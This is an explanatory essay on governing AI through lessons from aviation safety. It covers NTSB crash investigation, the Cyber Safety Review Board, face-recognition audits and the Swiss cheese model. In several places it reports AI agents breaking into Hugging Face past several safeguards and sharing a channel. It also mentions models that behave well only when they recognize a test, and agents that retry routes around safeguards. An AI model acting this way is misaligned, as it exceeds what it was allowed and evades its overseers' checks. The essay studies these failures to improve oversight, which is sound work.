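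The auditors told the companies about the results before publishing them. The table compares the first test with the repeat in August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

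Bad publicity would explain why the three companies in the first audit ended up ahead of the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, but nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have improved too. The companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. Guessing gender is also a different task from matching a face to a police database. NIST tested matching in 2019 and found that many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

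In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress regulated it. The campaigners had spent two years building their case, but the companies probably acted when they did because of the protests.

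Police kept using face recognition. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web, kept selling it to them and had less of a public reputation to protect than Microsoft. Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their restrictions in 2022. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million for a British government system that includes face matching. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law on police face recognition, and American immigration officers were already using it on their phones. The campaign changed what a few well-known companies sold, but only legislation could have stopped their competitors from selling it.

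### Professional bodies and research institutes

A nurse who called Science Friday suggested that software developers follow a professional society's standards, as nurses do, and Shneiderman thought this was reasonable. Nurses who ignore their profession's standards can lose their license to practice, but most software developers don't need a license. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel members who break its code of ethics, but it can't stop them from writing software.

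The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics may have little influence on its own. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Those who had seen the code made much the same choices as those who hadn't. The experiment tested a brief reminder, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of training or the threat of losing a license.

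Critics also worry that industry dominates these bodies. The Partnership on AI, which first hosted the AI Incident Database, began in 2016 with Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Shneiderman found its creation encouraging, but the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Companies bring technical knowledge and money, but a body that needs their membership fees will find it hard to criticize them.

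Universities are more independent but have far less money. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. US government agencies outside defense budgeted $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, so universities are also losing many of the people who could check companies' claims.

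Research institutes can also become part of the industry they study. In 2021 Shneiderman listed OpenAI among the industry-supported research centers that might contribute to better governance, and it is now one of the companies that most need oversight. Public funding can help researchers stay independent. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot program that gives researchers computing power, which they can use to study published models. They still need a company's permission, or a law requiring access, to examine its private models.

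## A public board to investigate AI failures

A law could let a public body examine private models without the company's permission. Shneiderman proposes a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States. According to Quartz, the board would oversee high-stakes algorithms while they run, investigate them when they fail, and report its findings to the public.

### Zoning boards, central banks and crash investigators

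The three models of oversight that Shneiderman named in 2017 each have gaps. A zoning board reviews plans, so it sees only drawings. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, monitors banks continuously, but it can notice a problem without getting anyone to fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors there when it collapsed in March 2023. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have the best evidence about what went wrong, but they get it only after people have been hurt.

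Shneiderman told Science Friday that an investigating board should be independent of other government agencies and separately funded, because it may have to investigate them. He said it should perhaps be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Its procedures and reports should be public so that others can criticize them. He left open whether anyone would have to obey its recommendations. He thought reviewing plans comes close to regulation, whereas a board that only investigates failures would be valuable without regulating anyone.

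He has since considered other arrangements. In a 2023 essay that Maryland Today summarizes, he asked whether existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could do the board's work instead. He also told GeekWire that the board might be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts. Such a team could help an agency that already investigates hospitals or cars, but it would have no investigation to join when a failure falls outside every agency's field.

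### How the NTSB investigates a crash

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The steps below combine the general procedure in the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* with what happened in this case.

1. The NTSB learns of an accident, and its managers decide how to respond.
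2. A "Go Team" of specialists travels to the site. Each one leads a group on a single subject, such as engines, weather, air traffic control or the crew's behavior. The groups NTSB (2024) describes meet every evening to compare progress, with no journalists or lawyers present.
3. The NTSB names "parties", organizations that lend it their experts. The FAA is automatically a party by law. The others usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions.
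4. Each group writes a factual report, which the parties check and the NTSB makes public. In major cases it may also hold a hearing. The one on the Washington collision lasted 33 hours over three days.
5. NTSB staff analyze the facts and draft the final report. The parties can submit their own conclusions but take no part in the analysis. The board's members, whom the president appoints, then decide on the probable cause at a public meeting.
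6. The board recommends changes to whoever can make them. It doesn't have to wait for the final report, and in March 2025 it issued urgent recommendations about helicopters near the airport. The final report followed in January 2026, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations.
7. Staff track each recommendation until the board closes it, which usually takes several years. The board publishes a verdict on each response. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means that the recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and that the board wants it to reconsider.

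The NTSB depends on the parties because it is small. InvestigateTV's *Fly By* reports that the board has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, and questions whether it can stay independent while relying on outside help. An aircraft maker knows its own design best, but it also has the most to gain if investigators blame the pilot. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the main safeguards are to bar anyone in a legal or litigation role from joining an investigation and to require everyone a party assigns to answer to the NTSB. These rules make it harder for a company to influence the conclusions, but they can't ensure that its engineers volunteer every damaging fact.

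### Why it makes no rules and assigns no blame

The FAA writes aviation's rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, and the NTSB can't order it to do anything. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, as Airways explains, the regulators may become part of an investigation. The FAA did in Washington, where the board found that the design of the airspace around the airport "posed an intolerable risk". If the NTSB had written the rules for that airspace, it would have been judging its own work.

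The separation also lets the NTSB recommend anything that would have prevented a crash. The FAA must weigh the costs of a major new rule against its benefits, and may reasonably reject a recommendation that would save few lives at great expense.

The NTSB's investigations do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities or blame", according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. If a crime caused the crash, the police or the FBI lead the investigation. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but the victims' lawyers can use the underlying facts. Hospitals' confidential safety reports have similar protection.

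As with NASA's reporting system, people have less reason to hide mistakes from a body that can't fine them. Warren Randolph, who directs the NTSB's aviation safety office, said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that companies needed protection from enforcement before they would share safety data with government. But the protection is incomplete, because the FAA takes part in every aviation investigation and can act against a pilot on its own evidence.

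### How often people follow its advice

In 2007 the NTSB reported that it had issued about 12,600 recommendations in 40 years, with an average acceptance rate of 82%. The yearly figures in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* rise only from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008, so they are probably running totals, in which a bad year would barely show. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and nine as unacceptable.

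An acceptance rate of 82% overstates the board's influence, though it is still impressive for a body that can't compel anyone. Recipients accept cheap recommendations more easily than expensive ones, and difficult cases can stay open for years. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analyzed the recommendations made to the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation with an unacceptable response or replaced it after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had an unacceptable response, and 15 were more than ten years old.

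One of the disputed recommendations would require flight data recorders on charter flights and similar services. The board made it in 2016 and has repeated it five times, prompted by later accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The recorders would not necessarily have saved them.

Counting accepted recommendations doesn't measure lives saved, either. In the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, concedes that the board's full impact is difficult to quantify because success means accidents don't happen.

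### The dispute over the Washington collision

The FAA received 33 of the 50 recommendations about the Washington collision. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's responses unacceptable. The main disagreement is over ADS-B In, which the FAA had not agreed to require. This equipment receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a collision. Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

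The FAA had acted on other points. It agreed with the Army to close a helicopter route near the airport (WTOP, 2026), and by September it had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more. Congress could settle the argument over ADS-B In with a law, but in July the Senate and the House were still backing different bills, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

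The board could not make the FAA act, but it made the refusal public. Anyone can now see which safeguard the FAA has not required and how much warning that safeguard might have given. If another collision happens, the FAA will have to explain its decision.

Public reports matter even more when a board has no other power, and many countries don't produce them. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports a complaint from IATA, the airlines' trade association, that countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules. China has not published one on the China Eastern crash of 2022. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigators usually blame a lack of qualified staff for missing reports, though some cases are politically sensitive because someone may have crashed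 the plane deliberately. The international rules generally call for a final report within a year, so a written duty to publish is not enough.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer security researchers had long wanted a board like the NTSB to investigate cyber incidents. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports on a Harvard workshop about adapting aviation's methods. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security. The board had about 15 members from government and the security industry, and it completed three reviews.

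| Published | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A flaw in Log4j, free software built into countless other programs | Warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers | Recommended replacing login codes sent by text message, which the hackers had intercepted |
| April 2024 | The theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers by hackers linked to China | Called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate |

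The Microsoft review is the best evidence that such a board can work in computing. Microsoft took two steps that the board had no power to order. In March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, it corrected its published theory of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key and admitted that it had not found evidence to support it. A month after the report came out, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security.

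The board had serious limits, however. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to cooperate. Its members had other full-time jobs, and some worked for companies in the industry they were reviewing. Biden's order told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies through a software update, but it never reviewed that attack. The Department of Homeland Security said others had already studied it closely. Homeland Security was also among the agencies the hackers had entered, and an investigator that depends on a government department will find it hard to examine that department's failures.

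At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, the opening statement praised the board's first two reviews, and the senators considered whether to establish it permanently in law. Congress had not done so by January 2025, when the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies, and that review stopped.

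A president can easily abolish a board that a predecessor created by executive order. Congress created the NTSB by law, gave its members fixed terms, and allowed the president to remove them only for specific failings. That protection isn't absolute, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But the NTSB still finished its report on the Washington collision.

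### Who investigates AI failures now

The NTSB already investigates some AI failures. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They also criticized Uber's safety culture and the driver, who had been looking at a phone. An accident board can therefore explain a machine learning failure in useful detail, at least when the system keeps good records and the investigation covers the company as well as the machine.

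No American body has the job of investigating failures of general-purpose models. California's attorney general is investigating the breach of Hugging Face, but prosecutors look for violations of the law and may never explain the technical causes. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but it too mainly checks compliance. METR and Redwood Research studied the causes, within limits that OpenAI set.

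Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would fill parts of the gap. The table sorts them by Shneiderman's three forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | Example from another field | What exists for frontier models | What a recent proposal would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of plans | Zoning board | Companies' own safety committees | A federal testing program that developers must join before releasing a model (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) |
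| Continuous monitoring | Federal Reserve | METR's work inside Anthropic, by invitation | Evaluators whom California assigns to large developers (AB 1, 2026) |
| Analysis after failures | NTSB | Investigations by invitation | Compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents (GovAI, 2026) |

GovAI's recommendation comes closest to the National Algorithms Safety Board. If a board with the NTSB's powers had existed in July 2026, it could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs when the company discovered its models' role in the breach. It could have named OpenAI and Hugging Face as parties to the investigation, used their engineers to interpret the records, and kept both companies out of the analysis. It would also have chosen its own questions, probably starting with the ones METR and Redwood left out, about the warning signs in May and OpenAI's safeguards.

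The board could then have sent recommendations to every developer that trains agents in a similar way, and published their replies. This follow-up may be as valuable as the investigation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have yet to learn lessons from disasters in other fields, such as the need to trace each requirement to the person responsible for it. Accident reports have been available for decades, so publishing more may change little unless someone keeps asking developers what they have done in response.

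An AI board would need to be selective, like the NTSB, which sends full teams to only a small share of accidents. It could reasonably start with a few investigations a year, choosing cases where an agent got past several safeguards or where the same fault could exist at other companies. The board should choose the cases itself, since a company or a minister could otherwise keep an embarrassing one off its list.

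### Can regulation speed up innovation?

AI companies and some politicians worry that public oversight would slow innovation. Shneiderman replies that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as he thinks it did in car safety and fuel efficiency. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) also argues that the American system for regulating cars can support both safety and innovation. Under that system, carmakers certify their own vehicles without needing approval for each new model, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect.

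Shneiderman told Science Friday that airbags save about 2,500 lives a year, but that early designs killed about 100 people a year until engineers improved them. The second figure looks too high, since official counts attribute about 290 deaths in total to airbags from 1990 to 2008. Regulation was partly responsible for those deaths. Federal rules made airbags standard, but required them to be strong enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt, and bags that inflated with that much force could kill a child. Regulators helped fix the problem by relaxing the test in 1997 and later requiring bags that adjust to the person in the seat.

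Fuel efficiency is a better example for Shneiderman. A 1975 law required carmakers to raise the average for new cars to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, roughly double the level of the mid-1970s. They came close, though high oil prices also encouraged them. The standard for cars then hardly changed for two decades. The economist Christopher Knittel estimated in 2011 that new vehicles could have become nearly 60% more efficient between 1980 and 2006 if their weight and power had stayed the same. They improved by about 15%, because carmakers used much of the technical progress to build heavier and more powerful vehicles. Knittel found that progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when standards were rising and fuel was expensive. The rules may have accelerated innovation then, but their clearer effect was to direct it toward efficiency rather than weight and power.

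A lack of rules can also hold innovators back. Fortune (2020) describes a project at NATS, the British air traffic control company, to let AI handle some of the work at Heathrow airport. The project leader's biggest obstacle was that aviation had no safety regulations for AI. Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first medical device of a new type took 34% longer to get American approval than the next one. Approval became faster once the regulator published clear guidelines, while technical novelty explained little of the delay.

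Other evidence favors the skeptics. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store and found that the EU's 2018 privacy law led about a third of apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half. Losing some of those apps may have done little harm, because they misused personal data or had few users. But the researchers concluded that many successful apps would never appear, and small developers are the least able to pay for compliance.

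The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues against caution using the same industry Shneiderman draws on. It acknowledges that rules on seat belts and backup cameras helped, but argues that slowing driverless cars did not make the public safer, because they are now far safer than human drivers. The best data support part of this argument. Researchers at Waymo, the leading operator, found that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. If driverless cars prevent deaths, each year of delay means more people die.

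That argument applies to the average safety of a mature product, but safety varies between companies. In October 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the car's safety. Waymo kept operating and expanded. Regulators could stop one company without stopping the technology because they investigated an accident instead of judging driverless cars in general.

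The effect on innovation therefore depends on the form of oversight. Reviewing plans can delay every product, including safe ones, and the delay is worst when nobody knows what the reviewers want. An investigating board mostly burdens companies that have had a serious failure, and its recommendations become rules only if a regulator or legislature decides they are worthwhile.

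## How far the comparison with aviation holds

Most of the mechanisms in Shneiderman's list already work in aviation in some form, and people who recommend them for AI usually point to how safe flying has become. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated a passenger's risk of dying in a crash or an attack on any airline in the world. MIT News' *Study* gives the figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
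|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer over this period, or roughly twice as safe each decade. The improvement has continued since. IATA (2026) counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers only jets, finds that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before.

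The year 2025 was worse than average. IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, while Boeing counted three accidents and 67 deaths. Boeing leaves out propeller aircraft. It also left out the Air India crash, which killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet classified the cause.

### What made flying safer

Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, attribute aviation's safety gains to more reliable engines, devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, flight simulators, better navigation and weather forecasts, and careful accident investigation. Only some of these are matters of governance, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

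There is strong evidence that better equipment has made flying safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. Over the past ten years, the third generation, which introduced electronic displays and terrain warnings, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The fourth, in which computers stop pilots from flying outside safe limits, had 0.04. Both generations flew under the same regulators during that decade, although airlines with newer aircraft may also train their pilots better. The types of accident that declined also match the hazards each generation's equipment addressed. Crashes into terrain were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second, and loss of control was 91% rarer in the fourth than in the third. Airbus sells fourth-generation jets, so it has an interest in this comparison, but it also credits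 regulation, training and safety culture.

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that large American airlines became much safer in the 1960s, when they adopted jets and air traffic control got better technology. Their accident rate then stayed roughly level from 1980 to 1996. Savage thinks this was mainly because the technology stopped improving. By 1980 the United States already had an independent crash investigator and NASA's confidential reporting system. Together they were not enough to keep the accident rate falling, though it might have risen without them.

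In 1978, small commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as large airlines. Regulators tightened the rules on their pilots, maintenance and equipment, and their accident rate then fell sharply. But Savage considers the main explanation to be the switch to larger turboprops, which reduced the share of their aircraft with piston engines from about three quarters to one quarter.

Governance did more to improve passengers' chances of surviving a crash. An average accident killed 80% of the passengers on board in the 1950s and less than 40% by the mid-1990s. Accident investigators contributed to this improvement. According to *Improving Air Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, airliners got smoke detectors and floor-level lighting because of lessons from a fire on an Air Canada jet in Cincinnati.

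Later figures are more favorable to governance. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits a joint team of government and industry that used voluntary reports to find hazards, and it also credits new aircraft and regulations. This is the FAA's account of its own program, and it has no comparison group.

Comparisons between countries provide some evidence of whether oversight makes flying safer, because airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Barnett found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that countries with better scores in the United Nations' audits of safety oversight tended to have lower accident rates. Airlines on IATA's audit register had 0.98 accidents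 per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But countries with weak oversight often also have poor airports, and their airlines may fly more turboprops, which had four times the accident rate of jets in 2025. Oversight probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

Equipment and governance also depend on each other. After the TWA crash near Dulles in 1974, the FAA made large American airliners carry a ground-proximity warning, which some airlines would otherwise have waited to install. The FAA could require the device only because engineers had already invented it. An AI regulator can similarly make every developer adopt a safeguard that works, but engineers don't yet have a reliable one for some risks, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

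### Normal accidents and high reliability

Aviation's record is also evidence in an older dispute about whether good organizations can prevent disasters in complex systems at all.

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

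Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems that are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. These systems are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can understand it and step in. Perrow thought such systems would eventually have a serious accident however well people ran them, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

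*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studies a promising counterexample, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs, and nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months. Yet the carriers performed very well. Rochlin and colleagues attribute this partly to constant retraining and the crew's freedom to act. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck must halt flight operations if they see danger, without asking a superior, and won't be punished for being wrong. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks visibly rose. High reliability theory grew out of this work and holds that organizations can avoid disasters through such habits.

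Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find serious problems with both theories. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing among the least complex and tightly coupled, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have classified industries partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Near misses don't settle the matter, because the many frightening ones that Scott Sagan documented with nuclear weapons could mean that the safeguards worked or that the world was lucky.

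High reliability researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so their studies don't show how many organizations had the same habits and failed anyway. The successful organizations also had unusual advantages. They understood almost all the technical aspects of their work, and their technology changed slowly. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Good habits can also lapse quickly. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how crew members on the submarine Greeneville did not question their captain, though their jobs required it. In 2001 the submarine surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people.

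Leveson and colleagues' argument that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system is more useful for AI. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, could share a message board and reach the internet. A developer could run each group of agents on a separate network with no common channel. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would stop one group's discovery from spreading to the rest.

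An AI company should copy the aircraft carriers' rule that anyone can stop an operation. But it can't expect the same results, because nobody understands a frontier model as well as carrier crews understood their ships.

### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is the usual argument for having several safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three checks each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

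*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

or 1 fault in 1,000. Now suppose half of each check's misses come from one shared cause. That cause hides 5% of all faults from every check. Each check misses another 5% for its own reasons, which is 5.3% of the faults that remain. The share that gets through is then

*0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.050*

or about 50 in 1,000. The table shows what happens with more checks.

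| Number of checks | Faults missed per 1,000, independent checks | Faults missed per 1,000, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 50 |

When misses have a shared cause, the third and fourth checks add almost nothing. Reducing the proportion of misses with a shared cause from half to a tenth would help far more, and three checks together would then miss only about 11 in 1,000.

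Separate safety checks often fail from a shared cause. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react quickly, and neither its own safety assessment nor the FAA's certification corrected that assumption. Similarly, an AI developer's testers, review board and outside auditor may all assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. If the model can recognize tests, all three can miss the same fault.

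Leveson and colleagues' objections to backup systems apply to this model too. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint, but the failure of one led to the failure of the other. The backup also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. An accident can also happen when every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs in 1999, its sensors produced a brief signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still descending. The fault was in how the parts worked together, not in any one slice.

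Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who based a method of classifying accidents on Reason's model, complained in 2000 that the model never said what the holes were. The model is a useful reminder to look beyond the last person who made a mistake, but it doesn't justify multiplying the checks' failure rates together unless someone has measured how often the checks miss the same faults. A developer can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many get past every check, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

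### Five differences between aircraft and AI

Lessons from an air crash last because the same laws of physics apply to every aircraft. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and every maker of pressurized aircraft could use the finding. A lesson about one AI model may not hold for the next, which is trained differently. But many lessons concern a model's surroundings. An unmonitored network connection, for example, is dangerous whichever model has access to it. Like AI developers, the Comet's designers didn't fully understand their technology, and the industry learned by investigating crashes.

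Aviation's failures are also easy to see and count. IATA counts an accident when someone dies or when the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. When a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice, there is no obvious event to count, and voluntary reports could miss the harm, as they did with Vioxx. But a break-in at a company by an AI agent is a distinct event, and investigators can treat it much like a crash if somebody notices it.

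Airlines have unusually good reasons to cooperate on safety. Pilots are on board when a plane crashes, and one airline's crash can frighten every airline's passengers. Oster and colleagues cite research by Savage suggesting that passengers can't easily tell which airlines are safer and so won't pay extra for safety. An airline therefore gives up little when it shares what it knows. But an AI developer's safety findings may reveal how it trains its models, and Anthropic cited competitors when it redacted METR's evidence. The risk of a shared disaster can also lead companies to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect each other, because another accident could have threatened them all. But most of them were local monopolies, while frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so developers will probably need a legal duty to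 share the findings that matter most.

AI's faster product cycle is a problem for investigators as well as certifiers, because a developer may replace a model before investigators finish their report on it. Aviation reports are also often late or missing. The faster cycle does have one advantage, because an AI company can change a model for all its users in a day, while airlines may need years to refit a fleet.

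The last difference is the most serious. A cracked wing doesn't look for a way around the inspector, but an agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, and an agent makes 300 independent attempts, its chance of getting through at least once is

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

An agent that learns from its failures could do better still. Defenders of the comparison can point out that aviation has long dealt with hijackers and bombers, whose victims Barnett's figures include, but that experience also shows how hard the problem is. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. For agents that work around their limits, computer security is a closer model than aviation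 safety, because its specialists expect an opponent to look for the weakest point.

### Which mechanisms carry over

These differences damage some of aviation's mechanisms much more than others.

| Mechanism | How well it carries over to AI | What AI needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Protected records | Well, especially since models change so fast | Storage that agents can't alter, and access to old model versions |
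| Reports of near misses | Well for escapes and break-ins, poorly for diffuse harm | Active searches for incidents, and studies of users |
| Independent investigation | Well | A legal right to evidence, and first findings within weeks |
| Approval of a fixed design | Poorly | Approval that lapses when the model or its permissions change |
| Calculated failure rates | Very poorly for agents | Teams that attack the safeguards before an agent does |

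The aviation mechanisms that carry over best to AI help people learn from failures, which limits how much protection they can offer. *Improving Air Safety* calls learning from past accidents the cornerstone of aviation's progress, but faults an American safety program for not also trying to anticipate new problems. Aviation could learn from accidents because even its worst crashes were limited in scale. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe on its first serious failure, developers would need to learn enough from near misses and stop before that failure happened.

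### Decades to adopt, months to develop

According to Research Features, Shneiderman wants research and testing to validate each of his 15 recommendations, and he thinks it unlikely that any industry will manage all of them. He expects the changes to "take decades to be widely adopted". He also warns that good components don't guarantee a good system, so products such as self-driving cars and social media platforms need more oversight than their parts do.

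Decades were tolerable in aviation because risk fell faster than traffic grew. Barnett puts the fall in the risk per boarding at about 7% a year, and Airbus forecasts long-term growth in passenger traffic of about 3.6%. If both continue, expected deaths change each year by a factor of

*1.036 × 0.93 ≈ 0.96*

which is a decline of about 4%. Suppose instead that the amount of work AI agents do doubles every year. With the same 7% improvement in safety per task, expected incidents would rise by 86% a year. Just to keep them level, developers would have to halve the risk per task every year, which took airlines about a decade. Even that assumes each task stays equally dangerous, while METR's November 2026 assessment found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. More capable agents can do more damage when they fail.

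Shneiderman's timescale is for wide adoption, but individual mechanisms can take much less time. NASA opened its reporting system 16 months after the TWA crash that exposed the need for one. Protected logs, near-miss reports and a rule that anyone may halt a test don't require a scientific breakthrough, so frontier developers could introduce them within months. Some validation can be quick too. A company could plant faults now and learn within weeks whether its checks miss closer to 1 in 1,000 or 50. Certification will take longer, because nobody yet has tests that reliably predict how a new model will behave in use.
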